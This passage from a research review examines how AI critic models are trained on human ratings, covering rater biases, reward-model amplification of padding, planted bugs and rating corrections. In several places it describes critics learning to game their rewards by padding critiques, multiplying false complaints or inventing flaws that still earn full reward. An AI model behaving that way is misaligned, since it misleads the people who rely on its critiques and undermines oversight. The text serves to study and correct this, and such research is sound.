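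Students in both large courses preferred the Llama model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4. Some students in the programming course said they liked getting plenty of detailed feedback, while others complained that the small model was wordy and generic. Liu and colleagues didn't have anyone check whether the feedback was right, so we can't tell from the votes which model made fewer mistakes. Students did catch some mistakes. One pointed out that the Llama model had recommended citing sources on generative AI from the early 2010s, when hardly any relevant papers existed.

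Students in these courses sometimes recognised the models. In operating systems, 76% identified the Llama feedback as AI-written and 51% identified GPT-4's, but the Llama feedback was by far the most popular. They made these guesses after choosing a favourite, so some may not have thought about the source until then. All seven writing students identified every source correctly. They knew their instructor's style, so loyalty could have contributed to the unanimous vote.

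### Experts and contractors with no work of their own to defend

People can also prefer model-written feedback when the work under discussion isn't their own. In *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), two trained writing instructors rated 105 comments on essays by American twelfth-graders. Some of the comments came from other instructors and some from four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' comments generally scored higher on six of the seven dimensions of quality, with tone as the exception.

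These raters had no grade at stake and knew how to teach writing, but they may have favored longer comments, as other people do. Across the whole dataset, the models' comments averaged 87 words and the instructors' 38, and the researchers attribute much of the models' advantage to this difference. Expertise and independence remove outcome bias, but not every other bias. The NeurIPS meta-reviewers, who were experienced and uninvolved, also favored padded reviews.

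Contractors have even less reason to favour one critique over another, provided they don't know who wrote it, but they may know too little to judge it well. The contractors that McAleese and colleagues hired reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but sometimes didn't know the particular libraries a task required. When writing critiques, they could decline any task but declined only 4%, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken, so they seldom declined for lack of knowledge. The same pool of people also rated critiques.

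### Rating one's own critique

Contractors aren't neutral when one of the critiques they rate is their own. For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors ranked their own descriptions of bugs they had inserted against model-written critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but didn't report how much higher. The contractors still occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

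Contractors had reasons other than vanity to prefer their own critiques. They knew their critique was true because they had created the bug, but they had to check everything the model wrote. They had also chosen the bug, so they may have considered it more important than the program's other flaws. And a description that is clear to its writer may confuse someone seeing the code for the first time.

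The task also gave contractors a reason to want the models to fail. OpenAI had asked them to insert bugs that an earlier critic missed at least once in three attempts. If a model caught the bug and explained it well, the bug looked less subtle. This may have made some contractors reluctant to credit the model, although nobody has tested this.

For evaluations, OpenAI made sure that no contractor rated their own critique. The reported preference for CriticGPT over human-written critiques is therefore free of any bias raters have towards their own work, which would have favoured the humans. OpenAI did not take this precaution for the training comparisons.

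People who rate a competitor's critique can be biased even when their own isn't shown. A reviewer who recommended rejection may rate another review higher for recommending it too, while a reviewer who liked the paper may rate that same review lower. This bias wouldn't show up in the averages of the NeurIPS data, because the two effects would cancel out. Researchers could look for it by checking whether reviewers gave higher ratings to reviews that shared their recommendation.

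## Training on the ratings and correcting them

When developers train a critic on human ratings, raters' random errors mostly average out, but their shared biases remain. Training can even strengthen a bias, because the critic can learn to do every time what raters only slightly prefer.

### From a rating to a habit

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in four steps:

1. A model writes several critiques of each answer.
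2. Raters score the critiques.
3. A reward model learns to predict how raters would rank the critiques overall.
4. The critic writes new critiques and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusts the critic so that it writes more like its high-scoring critiques.

Suppose raters like padding in model-written critiques as much as they did in the human-written NeurIPS reviews, where the padded version won 64% of the time. A single rater will still often prefer the plain version. But a reward model fitted to thousands of such ratings will learn that padding adds about half a point on average, and it will always score the padded one higher if two critiques are otherwise equal. The critic then learns to pad everything, which leaves raters with no plain critiques to compare against, so new comparisons no longer show that raters prefer padding.

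The same thing can happen with the number of complaints. Suppose a critic is equally likely to make two, three, four or five complaints, and 80% of its complaints are correct however many it makes. The reward model adds one point per complaint, and a program picks the critique with the highest score.

| Critiques to choose from | Average complaints in the chosen critique | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
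| 1 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The chosen critiques get longer, but the share of correct complaints stays at 80%. Selection can't go past five complaints because the critic never writes more. Training can, since a critic that learns to write five will sometimes write six, and the reward model will score those critiques higher.

Raters mark down false complaints when they notice them, but this may not be enough to stop the drift. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, one scientist accepted about 93% of the model-written complaints that another had called correct, and 46% of those called incorrect. At those rates, a complaint with only a 20% chance of being correct gets accepted 55% of the time. If a critique gains a point for each accepted complaint and loses one for each rejected complaint, adding that complaint raises the expected score by about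 0.1 points. A rejection would have to subtract about 2.3 points to discourage complaints that are more likely false than true.

### Choosing the best of many critiques

Saunders and colleagues studied selecting critiques without this kind of training. They trained their critic to imitate human-written critiques, then ranked its critiques by the predicted chance that a rater would call each one helpful.

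Selecting critiques by this prediction helped somewhat. The researchers asked the model to revise its own summaries with and without a critique. The results were noisy, but revisions made with a critique seemed better only when the critique was the highest-scoring of several.

Predicted helpfulness was less useful for judging the summaries themselves. A program that used it to tell honest summaries from misleading ones became more accurate with more critiques per summary, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained directly to predict whether a summary has any flaws.

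Some of the published samples fit the researchers' suspicion that predicted helpfulness favours nitpicks. A critique that corrected the spelling of "principles" had a predicted helpfulness of 0.73. Another, which said that a summary of what is strange about a story had left out an important feature of the story's world, scored 0.79. If a nitpick can score almost as high as a substantive complaint, these scores can make an honest summary with a typo look nearly as bad as a misleading one.

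The comparison may understate how useful helpfulness ratings are. The model that judged summaries directly was trained on people's decisions about whether a summary had flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that occasional carelessness in those decisions matters little with enough data. But on a harder task, where nearly everyone misses the same flaw, a model trained on such decisions would learn to miss it too, and judging an answer by its critiques might work better.

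In another test, people rated how severe the critiques of several answers were, and the researchers picked the answer whose critique was rated least severe. Choosing from four answers worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four. This result was also noisy, but a drop could mean that choosing from more answers favours those whose flaws the critic fails to explain, rather than those with fewer flaws.

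### Critics trained on ratings

CriticGPT is a better test of training on ratings. It made fewer nitpicks and false complaints than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had had much more training, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT with a budget closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version on naturally occurring bugs, even without the search that lengthens its critiques. Training on the ratings therefore did more than change the length of its lists. However, the same pool of contractors supplied the ratings for both training and testing, so a bias they share could have raised CriticGPT's test results too.

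*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, a 2025 classroom study by Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, gives some evidence on length. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the choices of teaching assistants in a university probability course. For each student's work, a teaching assistant saw two pieces of model-written feedback and could choose one, edit one or write something new. The training method, *direct preference optimization*, makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

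Ten current and former course staff then compared the trained model's feedback with GPT-4o's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%. Those who preferred GPT-4o's feedback praised it for being concise and clear, and said the trained model was sometimes too verbose. The study doesn't report whether training made the feedback longer.

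To measure accuracy, Woodrow and colleagues relied on GPT-4o as a judge:

| Score from 0 to 1 | Trained model | GPT-4o | Teaching staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Suggests improvements | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Positive tone | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The trained model scored highest for tone and lowest for suggestions. Training may have taught it to be pleasant rather than useful, but the comparison was with GPT-4o, a different model, and not with the same model before training. The judge also rated the course's own staff as the least accurate, which is a reason to distrust its scores. GPT-4o had already identified what to comment on in each student's work, so the training mainly changed how the model phrased its feedback, which included praise as well as criticism.

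OpenAI's later code reviewer also improved with dedicated training, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether that training used human ratings.

Developers can avoid ratings by rewarding a critic when its critique leads to a correct revised answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics trained this way became too cautious or too aggressive, because the reward did not directly teach them to tell right answers from wrong ones. It therefore trains that skill first and helpfulness afterwards. A revision can also succeed despite a useless critique, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

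### Planting flaws

The best-supported correction is to plant a flaw in the answer and tell raters what it is, which gives them less reason to judge critiques by their style. Many ordinary answers have no serious flaw, so planting one also ensures that there is one to find.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, a step they call *tampering*. An existing critic was supposed to miss each bug at least once in three attempts, but they didn't strictly enforce this rule.

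The researchers replaced that critic twice as their models improved, so that contractors had to come up with bugs that newer critics missed. They also trained models to tell edited programs from unedited ones. Small models struggled to do this, so the contractors had not left obvious traces that a critic could use instead of finding the bug.

Tampering takes a lot of time and skilled labour. Data collection took several months, and the published totals imply about 7,300 edited programs, each of which needed someone who could write a plausible bug. If someone else ranked the critiques, contractors couldn't favour their own descriptions, but a second person would then have to read each program.

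The main evidence that tampering helps is that critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers attribute this to low agreement between raters. But most of the training data came from tampering, so the weaker critics may also have learned from fewer examples, and many of the programs they learned from may have had no serious bug. GPT-4 scored the critiques in this test, using the questions that human raters had answered elsewhere, and the researchers report no human ratings of the weaker critics.

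If all four critiques on the screen catch the planted bug, raters have to rank them by their other complaints and their style, and the usual biases affect that ranking. Answers with planted flaws also always warrant at least one complaint, so a critic trained mostly on them gets little practice at recognising sound answers.

### Planted flaws aren't natural ones

The main weakness of planted flaws is that they differ from the mistakes models make by accident. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, when run without the search, had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

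Suppose one kind of error makes up 5% of planted bugs but 25% of natural ones. Complaints about this kind of error will rarely match the reference bug, so raters will rarely reward them, and the critic may stop making them. If the critic catches 80% of all other bugs and none of this kind, it finds 76% of planted bugs but only 60% of natural ones, and a developer who tests only on planted bugs won't see the difference.

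The researchers' own evaluation therefore included natural bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code. These bugs have the opposite problem of being easier to find, because raters had already found them, and less severe on average. The sample also excludes any bug that raters systematically overlook.

Trębacz and colleagues compiled a list of known flaws from an earlier code reviewer's comments that people had confirmed. They then measured how many of these flaws a newer reviewer found with different amounts of computing time. This avoids having to invent bugs, but the test can't show whether a complaint that isn't on the list is a new discovery or a false alarm.

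McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which would cost less than paying programmers and might produce bugs closer to the ones models make by accident. They left this to future work. Until then, developers can reduce the mismatch by mixing unmodified answers into the training data, as OpenAI did, but raters agree less about those answers.

### Asking separate questions

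When raters give a single overall score, a critique's fluency can make up for a false complaint. Asking separately about correctness, missed problems and nitpicks makes this easier to see, but it takes longer. OpenAI's raters had to answer six questions about each of four critiques.

Separate answers correct the training only if developers use them in training. OpenAI trained its reward model on the overall ranking, so a rater's answer about false complaints affected CriticGPT only if it also changed that ranking. OpenAI mostly used the other answers to evaluate critics afterwards.

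Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, put a separate judgement of the critique into the reward itself. They trained a model to review mathematical proofs by listing any problems and giving the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, as long as the review followed the required format, its reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's:

reward = 1 − |model's score − expert's score|

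Suppose an expert scores a proof 0.5 because it omits a detail. If a model misses that omission but invents a different gap and also scores the proof 0.5, it receives the full reward.

To prevent this, mathematicians rated whether the problems described in each critique were real and justified its score. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, then multiplied the original reward by the predicted rating. A critique based on an invented gap can therefore receive zero reward, even if its score for the proof is right. If the researchers had added the two numbers, it would still have received half the maximum reward.

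The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the second model, which the reviewer had been trained to satisfy. A stronger test would have mathematicians rate critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

### Scoring complaints one at a time

When raters score each complaint separately, a long list doesn't look good just because it is long, and a false complaint gets a low score even if it sits beside a good one. The drawback is the time it takes, which was about seven minutes per complaint in the *Nature* study.

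This doesn't fix the preference for minor complaints. Saunders and colleagues had raters judge critiques that mostly made a single point, and still suspected that their helpfulness model favoured nitpicks. They expected a model trained to predict severity to do better, but didn't train one.

Single scores also reveal nothing about what the critic missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, get around this by using human-written critiques instead of human ratings. Their critic compares two answers and says which is better. One model generates a list of points that a good critique should make, having learned to do so from human-written critiques. Another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. The score is

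2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated)

If the list has four points, a critique that matches two and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. One that matches two and misstates the other two scores 4/8, or 0.50, so a mistake lowers the score more than an omission does. Repeating a point in more words does not raise the score.

But the formula counts only the points on the list, so a critique could add five invented complaints about other things and keep the same score. Li and colleagues found that their method improved results on seven benchmarks for reward models. These benchmarks mainly test whether the critic chooses the better answer, so they don't show whether its critiques contain fewer false complaints.

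### Comparing critiques side by side

Comparing critiques side by side removes the effect of differences in raters' leniency, which account for about 23% of the noise in the NeurIPS data, and makes padding easier to notice.

This has little extra downside if developers only need rankings, which are all that a reward model like OpenAI's requires. But even a useless critique can rank first, so the critic may learn to write the least bad kind of critique when it would be better to say nothing.

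McAleese and colleagues cite a 2022 study that compared ways of rating chatbot conversations to justify side-by-side rating. They didn't test it against separate ratings of critiques. Side-by-side rating also doesn't guarantee high agreement. Saunders and colleagues' contractors agreed about 75% of the time when they ranked critiques, no more often than when they compared the summaries being critiqued.

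### Explanations and second checks

OpenAI's written explanations and spot checks should discourage careless ratings and identify people who misunderstand the instructions, but they won't reveal a bias that the checker shares with the rater.

The checks were also fairly sparse. At the median rate of 14%, someone who had completed 50 tasks would have had about seven checked. If one in ten of their ratings was careless, there would be a 48% chance that none of the careless ones was checked. The paper doesn't report how often checkers disagreed with a rating, or whether writing explanations made the ratings more accurate.

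An easier option is to have people choose their reason from a list. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) asked evaluators for the main reason they preferred one model-written critique to another: accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness. These answers are easy to count, but people may not know why they prefer something. Someone impressed by a critique's length would probably choose "thoroughness", so a bias toward length could be counted as a preference for thoroughness.

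### More raters for each critique

Averaging several ratings reduces random errors. A single judgement can depend a lot on chance, as some samples from Saunders and colleagues show. Three critiques made nearly the same complaint about one summary, that it should mention a group called the Transitioners. The model predicted similar scores for them, between 0.71 and 0.74, but the rater called one helpful and the other two unhelpful. The rater may have been rejecting repeats, although in another sample a rater accepted the same spelling correction three times.

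Extra raters are expensive, and it takes eight per review to reach a reliability of 0.8, according to the NeurIPS estimates for human-written reviews. Eight raters may be worth the money for a test set, where each verdict matters. For training, the same money could buy one rating each for eight times as many critiques, and the reward model will average out random errors across them. Neither option removes a bias that all the raters share.

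Models can supply some of the extra opinions. Shao and colleagues had a model review each proof many times, then check each reported problem several times and accept the problem only if most checks confirmed it. A proof received a low score only if enough reviews giving that score passed these checks. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labelling. The researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

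If each check is right 80% of the time and the checks are independent, the majority of five checks is right 94% of the time. But checks by the same model will share many mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

### Adjusting for length and leniency

Developers could also correct ratings after collecting them, for example by adjusting for length. In the padding experiment, padding added an average of 487 words to a review and 0.56 points to its rating, or about 0.11 points per 100 words. Subtracting that amount from the rating for every 100 words in a review would roughly cancel the advantage of padding.

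The adjustment would also penalise useful words. A critique that uses 300 words to quote the evidence for its complaints would lose about a third of a point, so a critic trained on the adjusted ratings might learn to leave the evidence out. Estimating the adjustment from ordinary ratings would be worse, because longer critiques often contain more real complaints, and the estimate would count some of the value of those complaints as bias. The figure of 0.11 comes from ten human-written reviews, and nobody appears to have tested it on model-written critiques. The length modifier in OpenAI's search makes critiques longer, so it isn't a correction of this kind.

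For leniency, the simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average score from all of that rater's scores. This only works if each person rates enough critiques. Someone who gives low scores to three reviews may be harsh or may have seen three bad reviews, and subtracting the average removes both kinds of difference. On the NeurIPS estimates, if each person rates n randomly chosen reviews, the reliability of one adjusted score is

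(1 − 1/n) / (1 + 1.467)

| Reviews per rater | Reliability after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.40 |

Without any adjustment, the reliability is 0.34. People in the NeurIPS study rated about three reviews each, so subtracting each rater's average would have made their scores less reliable. The correction would suit paid contractors who rate hundreds of critiques, provided they receive a random mix. When each person rates fewer critiques, subtracting only part of their average is safer.

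### Hiding the source

Raters who don't know whether a person or a model wrote a critique can't mark it up or down for that reason. Hiding the source takes almost no effort, and McAleese and colleagues and Woodrow and colleagues both did it. Neither study compared the results with ratings from people who knew the source, and the evidence on disclosure from other studies is mixed.

Raters may still guess a critique's source from its length and format, and contractors who ranked their own descriptions knew which ones they had written. Researchers can check by asking raters to guess the source after scoring. If raters guess well, it might help to rewrite every critique in the same format before rating, although a rewrite can add a false complaint or drop a true one.
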